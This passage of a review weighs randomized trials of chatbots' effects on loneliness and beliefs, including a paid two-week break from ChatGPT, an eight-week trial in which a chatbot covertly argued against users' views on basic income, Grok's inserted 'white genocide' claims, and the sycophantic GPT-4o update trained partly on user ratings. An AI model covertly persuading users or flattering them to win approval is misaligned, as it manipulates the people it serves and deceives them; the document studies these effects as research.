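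On average, participants were slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less at the end of the trial than at the start. As Fang and colleagues point out, everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so holidays or the change of season could explain both changes.

The comparisons between conditions should be more informative. The March 2025 version of the paper reported that people with either voice ended up slightly less lonely than people with text (coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03), and that people who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose any topic (0.03). A revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The original analysis held daily minutes of use constant, which is a mistake when the assignment affects the minutes. People with text spent 4.4 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and people with the engaging voice spent 6.2. Someone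 who used it for 5.5 minutes was keener than most of the text group but less keen than most of the engaging-voice group. Matching people on minutes therefore compares different sorts of people, which random assignment is supposed to prevent.

The result for heavy use drew attention. After adjustment for their starting levels, participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier (coefficient 0.03), socialized less (−0.05), were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot (0.10), and reported more problematic use (0.04), each with p < 0.0001. But the trial randomized only the mode and the topic. Participants chose how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes. The link between heavy use and these outcomes is therefore a correlation, as it would be in a survey.

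Loneliness could easily cause heavy use, and adjusting for loneliness at the start removes only part of that confounding. The adjustment is even weaker for dependence and problematic use, because the researchers first measured them after participants had used the chatbot for a week.

The randomized groups offer a rough check on whether extra use makes people lonelier. People assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot about 40 percent more each day than people assigned text, but they did not end up detectably lonelier. This is weak evidence, because the difference was less than two minutes a day, something about the voice may have offset the effect of the extra use, and a comparison of about 330 people per mode would probably miss an effect much smaller than 0.1 SD. A companion study of ChatGPT conversation logs covered far more use, but people in that study also chose how much to talk.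 To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to randomize the minutes, for example by capping some people's daily use.

### Chatbots against word games, journals and strangers

The choice of comparison group can affect what a trial appears to show. The University of British Columbia's news release *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial there that assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

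With about 100 students in each group, the trial could have missed a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 SD between the chatbot and the journal. Li (2025) reports the trial in the thesis *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* and more cautiously concludes that the chatbot's benefits were smaller than those of a human peer.

The right comparison depends on what the student would have done without the chatbot. If she would have spent the time alone, the journal is the better comparison, and the trial detected neither harm nor benefit from the chatbot. If she would have texted a classmate, the chatbot left her lonelier than texting would have. Dunigan Folk, who worked on the trial, described this to 404 Media as a trade-off in which people talk to AI instead of someone who would have been more rewarding to talk to. Li added that people do feel less lonely right after talking to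 a chatbot, but that "making people feel momentarily happy is not that hard." New students may also benefit unusually from texting a classmate, who could become a friend more easily than a random stranger in another city could.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. The games were neither social nor obviously beneficial, and they took the same time on the same devices for the same pay, so any difference between the groups would have come from the chatbot rather than from having a daily task. They found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, but with about 90 people per group, this trial too could have missed effects of 0.2 or 0.3 SD.

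Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had a larger impact on their relationships. They asked participants how much the chatbot had helped or harmed their social lives and scored how far each answer was from neutral, so people who felt greatly helped and people who felt greatly harmed would both score high. They did not randomly assign how humanlike the chatbot seemed to each person. People who wanted company more tended to see it as more humanlike, and they might have reported larger effects from any new social activity.

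The Flourish trial, which found a slightly steeper fall in loneliness, tested an app whose chatbot, Sunnie, encourages users to spend time with other people and suggests exercises such as paying someone a compliment or going for a walk. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, 486 students at three American colleges either got the app for six weeks or went on a waiting list. By week six, students with the app reported more positive feelings, by 0.33 SD (the test statistic implies an interval of about 0.12 to 0.54). The app had no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

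Some of that 0.33 SD may come from a general sense of support or a wish to give the expected answer, rather than from the chatbot, as the researchers acknowledge. Students with the app knew they had received something meant to help them, and students on the waiting list knew they hadn't. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and another holds shares in it. A comparison like Guingrich and Graziano's word games would have been a stricter test. The result is still plausible, because a chatbot that encourages people to talk to their friends should affect loneliness differently from one that keeps them talking to it.

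### Paying ChatGPT users to give up AI

Studies that assign a chatbot reveal little about people who already use one habitually. To study these people, Zhao and colleagues took AI away. They screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users on Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. To qualify, users had to spend at least 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, have had an account for at least a month, use Chrome as their main browser and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Of those screened, 625 took part between May and July 2026.

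Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84 percent of the participants, and only about 3 percent of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Most participants therefore did not treat ChatGPT as a companion.

The researchers grouped participants by how heavily and for how long they had used ChatGPT, then randomly assigned people within each group to give up AI assistants for 14 days (306 people) or one day (319 people). A browser extension blocked 36 AI web addresses and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages from any device, including phones. The researchers could detect the use of other assistants on a phone only if participants admitted it. Among those who answered the final survey, 81 percent of the two-week group and 92 percent of the one-day group had complied fully.

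Participants answered a survey before the break and four more during the two weeks, along with short daily questionnaires. Zhao and colleagues compared how much the two groups changed from the first survey. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group. Dividing by the 81 percent who complied fully would give about 0.12 SD for a complete break. This is probably too high, because people who used some AI during the break still gave it up for part of the time.

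People in the two-week group also reported more in-person interactions (0.18 SD) and more social support (0.10 SD), and the gap in daily socializing grew over the two weeks. Their emotional state, general well-being and time spent working did not change significantly.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI displaces small exchanges with other people. Someone without ChatGPT may phone her mother for a recipe or brainstorm with a colleague. In written answers at the end, about 8 percent of the two-week group described asking people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, and 19 percent described seeking out more interaction. But 42 percent reported little or no change in their social lives.

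The pattern across users fits this explanation only partly. If AI crowds out contact with other people, those who use it most each day should gain most from stopping, yet daily use made no difference to the effect on loneliness. The effect was larger among people with older accounts. The researchers suggest that long-standing users may have come to rely on AI for more kinds of help, but they did not randomize account age, and early adopters may differ from later ones in many other ways.

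Two weeks after the break ended, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 SD (the p-value of 0.016 implies an interval of about −0.30 to −0.03). It would be surprising if the effect grew after people could use AI again. The original reduction of 0.10 SD is well inside the interval, so the increase may be noise.

### Could something else explain the result?

The $40 limit excluded users who would have wanted, say, $100 a week to give up AI. They might be the people who depend on it most or benefit most from it, so the estimate could be too low or too high for ChatGPT users in general. But this doesn't bias the comparison between the two groups, because everyone in both had accepted the price.

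Dropout is a more serious threat. In the two-week group, 86 percent of people completed the study, compared with 74 percent in the control group. The difference probably has to do with money. People in the two-week group would receive $80 for giving up AI, while those in the control group had earned their $5.71 after a day and could then earn only the survey payments. The two-week group therefore kept some people of a kind who dropped out of the control group.

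The extra finishers make up about one in seven of those who finished in the two-week group. In the worst case, they would be the group's least lonely members. If scores are normally distributed, removing them would then raise the group's average loneliness at the final survey by about 0.25 SD, enough to turn a benefit of 0.10 SD into a harm of 0.15 SD. Dropout is very unlikely to be that selective, and the earlier surveys would limit the error, but the result still depends on an assumption about the people who left.

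Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data, and their main analysis used every survey that each person answered, including surveys from people who later left the study. But neither method would correct for the bias if people left the control group because they had been miserable for two weeks and no survey had recorded it.

Dropout is also a problem in trials of assigned use. In the flattery trial, 15.7 percent of people in the AI groups did not complete all their sessions, while 10 percent of the group without AI did not complete its two surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in dropout across conditions, but their test statistic fits a comparison of only three groups, presumably the three with AI. The gap between those groups and the one without AI is larger than chance would usually produce. This makes comparisons with no AI less secure, but it doesn't undermine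 the comparison between flattering and neutral versions.

Participants in a deactivation experiment also know what they have given up, and many will have read that time away from screens is good for them. They may give the answers they think the researchers hope for, which is called a demand effect. Their expectations can also change how they really feel, and researchers can't distinguish the two effects from survey answers. Asking the control group to stop for one day was meant to reduce the problem, since everyone then takes part in a study about giving up AI. It can't remove the problem, because people still know whether they stopped for a day or a fortnight.

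Emotional state didn't change significantly, which counts against demand effects, because someone trying to please the researchers would presumably say that she felt happier as well as less lonely. The follow-up results are less reassuring. People in the two-week group reported spending much less time on AI than the control group (0.43 SD less), but the groups did not differ significantly in messages or time in the ChatGPT usage records, which only about half the original participants shared. The records are noisy and don't cover other assistants, so the self-reports could be accurate. But the same discrepancy would also appear if people overstated how much they had changed.

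A better control group might give up something else, such as online shopping, for the same two weeks and the same payment. Both groups would then expect to benefit from a break and have the same reason to stay until the end.

The analysis also departed from the plan that Zhao and colleagues had registered, which was to compare the groups on the final survey, adjusting for baseline scores. Their main result instead comes from a model that uses all the surveys and adjusts for demographic characteristics. They disclose the changes and report that the results hold without the demographic adjustment. Using all the surveys is arguably better, because it makes the estimate more precise. But changing the model after registering a plan gives researchers room to favor a particular result, even unintentionally, and the p-value of 0.028 was not far below the usual threshold of 0.05. The reweighted analysis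 did compare the groups on the final survey, and its estimate was similar in size and direction, which suggests that the choice of model didn't create the effect.

The trial is reasonable evidence that giving up AI for two weeks makes some regular users a little less lonely. It is much weaker evidence about how much less lonely, and dropout and expectations could each explain much of the measured effect.

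### What happened when people gave up Facebook and Instagram

Zhao and colleagues took their design from research on social media, where trials have been far larger. *The effect of deactivating Facebook and Instagram on users' emotional state* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. The treatment groups deactivated their accounts for six weeks, and the control groups for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD in the Facebook treatment group and by 0.041 SD in the Instagram treatment group.

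An earlier experiment by Allcott and colleagues, *The welfare effects of social media* (2020), had about 1,700 participants, some of whom left Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Subjective well-being rose by about 0.09 SD among those who left, and they spent more time with friends and family. The later estimates are smaller, but the experiments measured well-being differently and in different years, so the comparison doesn't show that the 2020 estimate was too high.

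The trial found no significant effect of giving up AI on emotional state, but it would probably have missed an improvement of 0.06 SD, the size of the effect of giving up Facebook. If it measured emotional state about as precisely as loneliness, it had only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect that small.

Another advantage of the Facebook and Instagram experiments was that Meta, which owns both platforms, took part, so the researchers could use the platforms' own login records. Zhao and colleagues had to build a browser extension and trust participants about everything it couldn't record. On the other hand, a heated election campaign may be an unusually good time to be off Facebook, so the benefit might be smaller in a quieter month.

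### Why adding and removing a chatbot can give different answers

A trial that takes a chatbot away might find that loneliness falls by 0.10 SD. This would imply that a trial assigning one would raise loneliness by 0.10 SD only if the two trials changed the same activity for the same kind of people, and if the effect appeared and faded at the same speed.

The trials changed different activities. Participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues had short conversations at the researchers' request, some on set topics such as what they were most grateful for. The people who gave up AI mostly lost help with work and everyday questions. A five-minute evening chat may replace five minutes of television, while a question to ChatGPT at work may replace a question to a colleague. If so, the assigned chats could have no effect on loneliness even though giving up the work tool reduces it.

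Trials that assign a chatbot and trials that take one away also tend to study different people, though the groups overlap. Zhao and colleagues describe trials that introduce people to AI as studies of new adopters, and contrast them with the established users in their own trial. But nearly half of the participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, so for them the trial measured the effect of adding a daily conversation to an existing habit. Researchers will find fewer real newcomers each year, and the people who still haven't tried a chatbot will be an unusual group. Removal gets easier to study as more people become users, but removal trials can't show how chatbots affect people who have never used one.

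Short trials can understate effects that build up slowly and may be slow to reverse. Suppose that two years of heavy use make someone lonelier by 0.2 SD. Half of this comes from asking other people fewer questions, which she could reverse right away, and the other half comes from friendships that have lapsed. A two-week break would recover only the first 0.1 SD. A month-long trial with new users would also miss the effect of lapsed friendships, because the users' friendships would still be intact. Both trials would accurately measure the short-run effect but understate the long-run effect by half.

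Novelty can have the opposite effect. A break from AI may feel refreshing for two weeks but inconvenient by the third month, just as the appeal of the warm chatbots faded over 20 sessions. Researchers could check by randomly assigning people to stop for two weeks, three months or six months. If loneliness kept falling, that would suggest friendships were slowly recovering. If it rose again, that would suggest the novelty was wearing off. At $40 a week, a six-month break would cost about $1,000 per person, and the people willing to accept it would probably be even less typical than those who agreed to two weeks.

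## Experiments on political and factual beliefs

A single conversation with a chatbot can change an opinion by several tenths of a standard deviation, far more than any trial has found for loneliness. The evidence comes mostly from survey experiments, in which paid participants have an assigned conversation and answer questions right afterward. When researchers let people talk about whatever they liked for eight weeks, a chatbot that covertly argued with them changed their opinions about a tenth as much.

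### Conversations arranged to persuade

In the best-known early study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked about 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average and was still that low two months later. Later trials also found large effects. The *AI Trials Observatory* (2026), a running review by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg, covers nine trials on conspiracy beliefs, and Velez and colleagues report an average reduction of 0.45 SD across them.

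Chatbots can also change political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 models on 707 issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual had a much smaller effect. The most persuasive models made many more factual claims, but those claims were less often accurate. About 40 percent of the effect remained after a month.

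In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates before national elections. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the corresponding shifts were around 10 points. The chatbots persuaded people by presenting relevant facts and evidence, according to the summary in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026).

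People who have just heard an argument may say they agree with it out of politeness. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) therefore measured political behavior as well as attitudes. It found sizable effects on both, so politeness is unlikely to fully explain the results.

All these experiments measure how much a persuasive conversation changes the beliefs of people who have one. The researchers chose the topic, told the chatbot to argue and paid people to take part. If such a conversation shifts beliefs by 0.36 SD but only 1 user in 100 has one in a given year, the average across all users shifts by 0.0036 SD. Hackenburg and colleagues called this a critical bottleneck, because it was unclear whether people would have long political discussions with a chatbot outside a paid survey.

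### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla designed their trial to study the effects of chatbot conversations that nobody had arranged. They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and a phone app, and invited nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email. For four weeks, they paid participants to use it for everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to it and trust it.

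In August 2026, Velez and colleagues randomly assigned 3,160 active participants to three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue briefly against their view on universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Another 1,106 used an ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but their final survey included one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. Everyone could discuss whatever they wanted and earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

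The researchers chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to influence. Politicians rarely discuss it, so many Americans have no firm view, and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs and money. AI companies might also have a motive to promote it, as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

Even so, only a third of the covert chatbot's group had encountered the subject after five weeks, though the researchers had expected nearly everyone to. They then gave all three groups an economics news story and suggested conversation topics, and by the end the share had reached 60 percent.

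The covert group's views moved by 0.034 SD toward the side the chatbot argued for (interval −0.000 to 0.069). The open conversation moved views by 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41). One survey question, on paying every adult $1,500 a month, also served as a hypothetical ballot. Covert persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7), and an effect near the top of that interval would decide many elections. The open conversation shifted the vote by 21 points.

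These figures combine shifts in opposite directions, because the chatbot argued against each person's existing view. Opponents of basic income moved 0.057 SD toward it and supporters moved 0.022 SD away from it, so the two sides came slightly closer while the group's average opinion barely changed. A company promoting a policy would instead push everyone the same way. The trial doesn't show how far such a push would move people who already agreed with the policy.

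Some users noticed the covert persuasion. Compared with people who had the ordinary chatbot, the covert group rated their chatbot 0.13 SD higher on trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD higher on seeming biased, and were 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues infer that a company trying this could alienate its customers, but the evidence is thin. Each of the four differences only just passed the significance threshold after correction for multiple questions (p = 0.049), and the covert group trusted the chatbot as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. However, the weekly payment gave people a reason to keep using the chatbot even if they had begun to dislike it.

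The effect on perceived bias was more than three times the effect on opinion, so detecting it without baseline data would take about 1,100 people per group, compared with 13,600 for the change in opinion. Asking users whether a chatbot seems biased could therefore give an early warning, though it would miss any slant that users don't notice.

### Why one open conversation did more

The effect of a slanted chatbot on a whole population is roughly a product of three factors:

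average shift = how often the topic arises × how often the chatbot takes a side × how far people then move

The first two factors determine what share of people hear an argument. In the trial, that share rose by 51 percentage points. This is less than the 60 percent who encountered any mention of basic income, because some mentions didn't argue the assigned side. Multiplying 0.51 by the complier effect of 0.068 SD gives the overall effect of about 0.034 SD.

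Limited exposure explains only a factor of two in the tenfold gap, although Velez and colleagues emphasize that persuasive conversations rarely occur in ordinary use. If the people who heard a covert argument had moved as far as those in the open conversation, the overall effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 SD. The other factor of five comes from how little each exposed person moved. The estimated effect on those exposed (the complier effect) is imprecise, but even the top of its interval, 0.136 SD, is far below 0.36.

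One likely reason is that the covert arguments were short. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical open one. The covert arguments were also asides in a conversation about something else.

Timing probably matters as well. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect right after it ended, whereas many people in the covert group had last heard an argument days or weeks earlier. The covert chatbot's effect was 0.099 SD among participants who had a conversation where the subject could come up in the 24 hours before finishing the survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had one in the seven days before. The researchers chose these comparisons after seeing the data, and participants chose when to discuss money or work, so this is only suggestive evidence that the effect fades.

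A test on the same platform before the main trial provides better evidence. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that defended social media's effect on mental health or to one that gave a balanced account, and paid them to discuss the subject. The two groups' attitudes differed by 0.17 SD while the instructions were active, by 0.10 SD three weeks later and by 0.03 SD at the final survey, about nine weeks after the instructions ended. The decline was larger than chance would explain. Changes in belief about conspiracy theories faded much less in the study by Costello and colleagues, perhaps because people had examined their own evidence in detail.

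If effects fade within weeks, a slanted chatbot would have to keep repeating its message to maintain its influence, which would level off instead of growing year after year. The weekly surveys are consistent with this, since the estimates stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 SD throughout the treatment. But the surveys included only one question about basic income, and most people heard nothing about it in the first five weeks.

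The trial can't show whether repetition increases the effect. The researchers used conversations from before the treatment to predict who would hear the most arguments. The top third went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations each and the bottom third 0.78, yet the effect was no larger among people with higher predicted exposure. If each conversation moved someone by 0.03 SD, the effect in the top third would be only about 0.03 SD larger than in the bottom third. That difference is smaller than the standard error of a comparison between groups of that size, so the trial would probably have missed a cumulative effect even if there was one.

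### How often politics comes up

Anthropic has published several counts of political conversations with Claude. *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) covered all the company's products during the 2024 presidential election. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations from one week in September, and *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gave figures for Election Day. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, in the newsletter Free Systems, used Anthropic's public data on conversation topics from April and May 2026.

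| Period | What was counted | Share of conversations or use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 overall | Elections | Under 0.5% | Anthropic |
| Weeks before the 2024 election | Elections | Just over 1% | Anthropic |
| April–May 2026 | Politics and public record | About 0.5% | *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* |
| September 2026 | Politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% | Anthropic |
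| September 2026 | Elections or voting | 0.51% | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Whom or what to vote for | About 0.01% | Anthropic |
| Election Day 2026 | Politics, broadly defined | About 10% | Anthropic |
| Election Day 2026 | Elections or voting | More than 5% | Anthropic |

The share of conversations counted as political varies about tenfold with the definition of politics. "Politics and public record" is one of 189 topics, and each conversation counts only toward its main topic, whereas the 5.75 percent includes academic research on policy and help with government services. Requests for voting advice are the rarest. The 0.01 percent is equivalent to 25 conversations in the sample, and EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reports that it is the upper end of the confidence interval.

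A small share of conversations can still reach many people. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 80 in eight weeks. If 0.51 percent of everyone's conversations were about elections, about a third of such users would have at least one conversation about them in that time. The real proportion is lower because some people discuss politics repeatedly and others never do. For example, basic income came up in about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations, and people in that group had about 65 conversations each. If those mentions had been spread evenly, they would have reached nearly 90 percent of the group, but they reached 60 percent.

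Political conversations also become more frequent around elections. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports that eight states with primaries in May had about 20 percent more political conversations than expected from the trend in 22 states that voted later. The share of conversations about elections or voting then rose about tenfold between late September and Election Day. Velez and colleagues cite the September figure as evidence that opportunities for persuasion are rare. That is true in an ordinary week, but they are much less rare on Election Day.

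They also argue that people who raise politics with a chatbot tend to be politically engaged and hard to persuade. That may be right for presidential races. But Anthropic found that users asked Claude for help deciding how to vote much more often in judicial races and ballot measures. Someone choosing between two unfamiliar judges has no firm opinion for the chatbot to overcome.

It is harder to say how often chatbots take a side. Only 3 percent of political conversations with Claude in April and May ended in advice or a recommendation, but explanations can also be slanted. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* points out that persuasion experiments don't track how often models use manipulative tactics. Without that frequency, researchers can't use a measured effect on people who hear an argument to estimate the effect on a population.

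Suppose that a third of users discuss an election with the chatbot in the two months before it, and that the chatbot favors the same candidate with half of them, moving each of that half 0.068 SD toward the candidate. The average shift across all users is then 0.011 SD. If preferences are normally distributed around an even split, about 4 or 5 in every 1,000 users would change sides, moving the margin between the candidates by nearly one percentage point among users.

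### How far the result applies

Velez and colleagues conclude that chatbots may be less able to persuade people covertly than many fear. They list several features of their trial that could make its result too high or too low.

They studied only one issue, basic income, which has low salience. They expect smaller effects on a polarized issue such as abortion, where people have heard the arguments before. People also raised polarized issues less often on their platform, where 0.04 percent of conversations concerned abortion and 0.3 percent immigration, compared with 1.8 percent about economic problems. So the estimate is probably too high for the main issues in a national campaign. It may be about right for obscure ballot measures, which, like basic income, voters haven't thought much about.

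Paying people to use the chatbot gave it more chances to argue, and adding the news story and suggested topics gave it even more. At the rate before those additions, the same exposure would have taken another 11 weeks. But people who talk to a chatbot to earn $4 may read its replies less carefully than people who ask it a question they care about.

The **restrained instruction** works in the opposite direction, perhaps strongly. The researchers told the chatbot to mention basic income no more than once in a conversation, and their software removed some closing paragraphs that sounded forced. They later counted about 18 conversations per participant that could have led to the subject, but the covert chatbot mentioned it in only 11 percent of them. This suggests that the chatbot's restraint limited exposure more than a lack of opportunities did. A company could have its chatbot raise a subject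 more often, or train the model to persuade, which Hackenburg and colleagues found more effective than changing its instructions.

A more forceful chatbot would be easier to notice. Participants rated the openly persuasive conversation 1.28 SD more biased than a conversation about an unrelated topic. The researchers also generated openly persuasive replies to messages that had led to covert mentions, and a program that predicts users' preferences scored the covert replies 0.41 SD higher than the open ones. A company might still find a level of persuasion between covert and open that moves opinion more than 0.034 SD without provoking many complaints, but the trial tested only one point on that scale.

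Finally, **participants knew that they were in a study** and that they might encounter persuasive information. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found in two experiments with 3,208 people that warnings reduced persuasion by 48 percent. If the consent form had worked equally well, the covert effect without it would have been about 0.065 SD. That estimate is probably too high, since people had read the form weeks before the treatment began. The people in the open conversation had read the same form and still moved by 0.36 SD, so the form can't explain much of the gap between the open and covert effects.

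The trial is therefore good evidence that brief, occasional asides on one issue have little effect over two months. It is weaker evidence about what a company determined to change users' beliefs could do, and it did not test a chatbot that is unintentionally slanted on hundreds of subjects.

### When nobody knows which beliefs to measure

For a while in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The company blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed almost immediately, because the claims had nothing to do with their questions. A researcher who wanted to measure the effect on beliefs would also have known what to ask about.

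An unintended slant would be harder to study. If a company trained a new model on replies that its testers preferred, the model's replies might become slightly more favorable toward nuclear power and slightly less favorable toward moderate drinking and marriage counseling, though nobody chose these changes. Each change would appear only when a user asked about that subject, so it would never look out of place. Because the slant covers many subjects, it could appear in far more conversations than an argument about basic income could.

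Researchers could register their questions and analysis in advance, then randomly assign people to the old or new model and ask both groups about a wide range of beliefs. With 200 questions, about 10 differences would be significant by chance. Dividing the significance threshold by 200 prevents this, but detecting a change of 0.03 SD in a single belief would then take about 45,000 people per group instead of 17,400.

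A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported effects that are false. In its standard form, researchers rank the p-values from smallest to largest and give each a threshold of 5 percent times its rank, divided by the number of questions. They find the largest p-value that is no higher than its threshold, then report that result and every result with a smaller p-value. If 20 of the 200 questions have p-values of 0.005 or less, all 20 pass, since 0.05 × 20 ÷ 200 is 0.005. Dividing the 5 percent threshold by 200 would instead require a p-value of 0.00025 or less for each. With the less strict method, about one of the 20 reported effects may be false.

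Researchers can also test all the questions together. They divide each estimated difference by its standard error and square the result. If the new model has no effect, these squares average about 1. With 5,000 people answering every question in each group, the standard error is 0.02 SD, so a true change of 0.02 SD in every belief, some up and some down, would raise the average to about 2. With 200 unrelated questions, the average would rarely exceed 1.2 by chance. Researchers could therefore be confident that the new model was changing beliefs even though most of the individual changes were too small to detect. Answers to real survey questions are related to each other, so researchers would have to estimate how much the average varies by chance by repeatedly shuffling the group labels.

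The joint test is hard to run with 200 questions because few people will answer that many carefully. If each person answers a random 20 instead, the study needs ten times as many people to get the same precision on each question. The test also can't identify which beliefs changed. If researchers suspect a general tilt to the left or right, they can gain statistical power by averaging the relevant answers into one index, but the index would miss changes that cancel out.

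The battery should cover more than people's own positions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to a chatbot that posed as a supporter of either party and agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had chosen. The conversations did not detectably change how extreme people's own positions were. But when the chatbot agreed with them, people then saw the other party's members as 11 points closer to their own view if it had posed as a supporter of that party than if it had posed as a supporter of their own.

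A survey limited to policy opinions would have missed this change, which was also temporary. Only one of the polarization effects that Kim and colleagues found was still significant at least four weeks later: people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still saw fellow party members as further from their own view.

Auditing the models' answers can help researchers choose survey questions. Before recruiting anyone, they can put the same questions to both models many times, on thousands of topics, and look for systematic differences in the facts, sources and conclusions. This is far cheaper than surveying people. They can then rank the topics by the size of the difference multiplied by how often users ask about them, and base the survey on the highest-ranked topics. Frequency matters because a large difference on a topic nobody asks about would have no effect on the population.

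Some companies already do part of this work. Anthropic, for example, audits Claude for political bias and has published its method and test questions. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could detect when a chatbot starts giving more politicized answers to the same prompts. An audit designed to choose survey questions would also need to cover subjects such as health, money and relationships.

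Researchers should register the resulting list of subjects before measuring anyone's beliefs, and include some subjects on which the two models gave the same answers. If the groups' beliefs differ as much on those subjects as on the others, the cause is probably dropout or some other flaw in the study rather than the slant in the models' answers.

Audits also have limits. Standard questions may not show how a model answers when it has memory of a user's past conversations, or what it leaves out when a user asks something vague. Comparing two models can't reveal a slant they share. To find that, auditors would have to compare the answers with the best available evidence, and on many moral and political questions evidence alone can't determine which answer is neutral.

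## Company rollouts, model changes and outages as experiments

An AI company can randomly choose which users get a new model first, which makes the release a randomized trial with far more participants than outside researchers could recruit. Companies already compare models this way, but they mostly record whether users like the new model and keep using it. No AI company seems to have published results from a rollout that measured users' well-being or beliefs. The closest precedents come from Facebook. Researchers have also studied chatbots that changed or disappeared for other reasons, but this evidence is weaker because neither the affected users nor the timing was chosen at random.

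### How a company compares two models

In a typical randomized rollout, software converts each account's ID into an effectively random number from 0 to 99. Accounts with the number 0 get the new model and the rest keep the old one. Each account keeps its number during the experiment, so its owner doesn't switch between models. The company assigns new numbers for the next experiment, because otherwise the same people would get every new model first and the effects would accumulate in that group.

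If nothing goes wrong, the company raises the share of accounts with the new model in stages, perhaps to 5 percent, then 20, then 100. At each stage it can compare those accounts with the ones still waiting. The comparison ends when everyone has switched, unless the company keeps a holdout. If accounts with the number 99 stay on the old model for another six months, for example, the company can also look for effects that take months to appear. Comparing people who chose the new model from a menu with people who didn't would bring back confounding.

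OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's A/B tests recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. Companies also commonly track retention, the share of users who come back after a week or a month. These measures cost almost nothing and cover people who would never answer a survey. But they can miss changes in mood, because someone can rate the replies highly and return every day while becoming lonelier.

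### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

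The update scored well on most of OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The company went with the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called that the wrong decision.

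The A/B test did not reveal the problem because people often like flattery. A larger test would only have measured their approval more precisely. The training made this worse because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal, so the model had partly learned to produce replies that people rate highly. Good ratings in the A/B test were therefore weak evidence that the replies were good for people.

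A well-being survey could have missed the effect of ChatGPT's flattery. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks of flattering conversations about personal dilemmas lowered satisfaction with real-world interactions by 0.20 SD, compared with a neutral version. A survey could detect an effect that large with about 390 people per group. But most people don't use ChatGPT mainly for personal dilemmas. If a tenth of users had such conversations and nobody else was affected, the average effect would be 0.02 SD, and the survey would need about 39,000 people per group. The effect might also take three weeks to appear. Asking users whether the chatbot tells them what they want to hear would probably work faster, if they notice the flattery.

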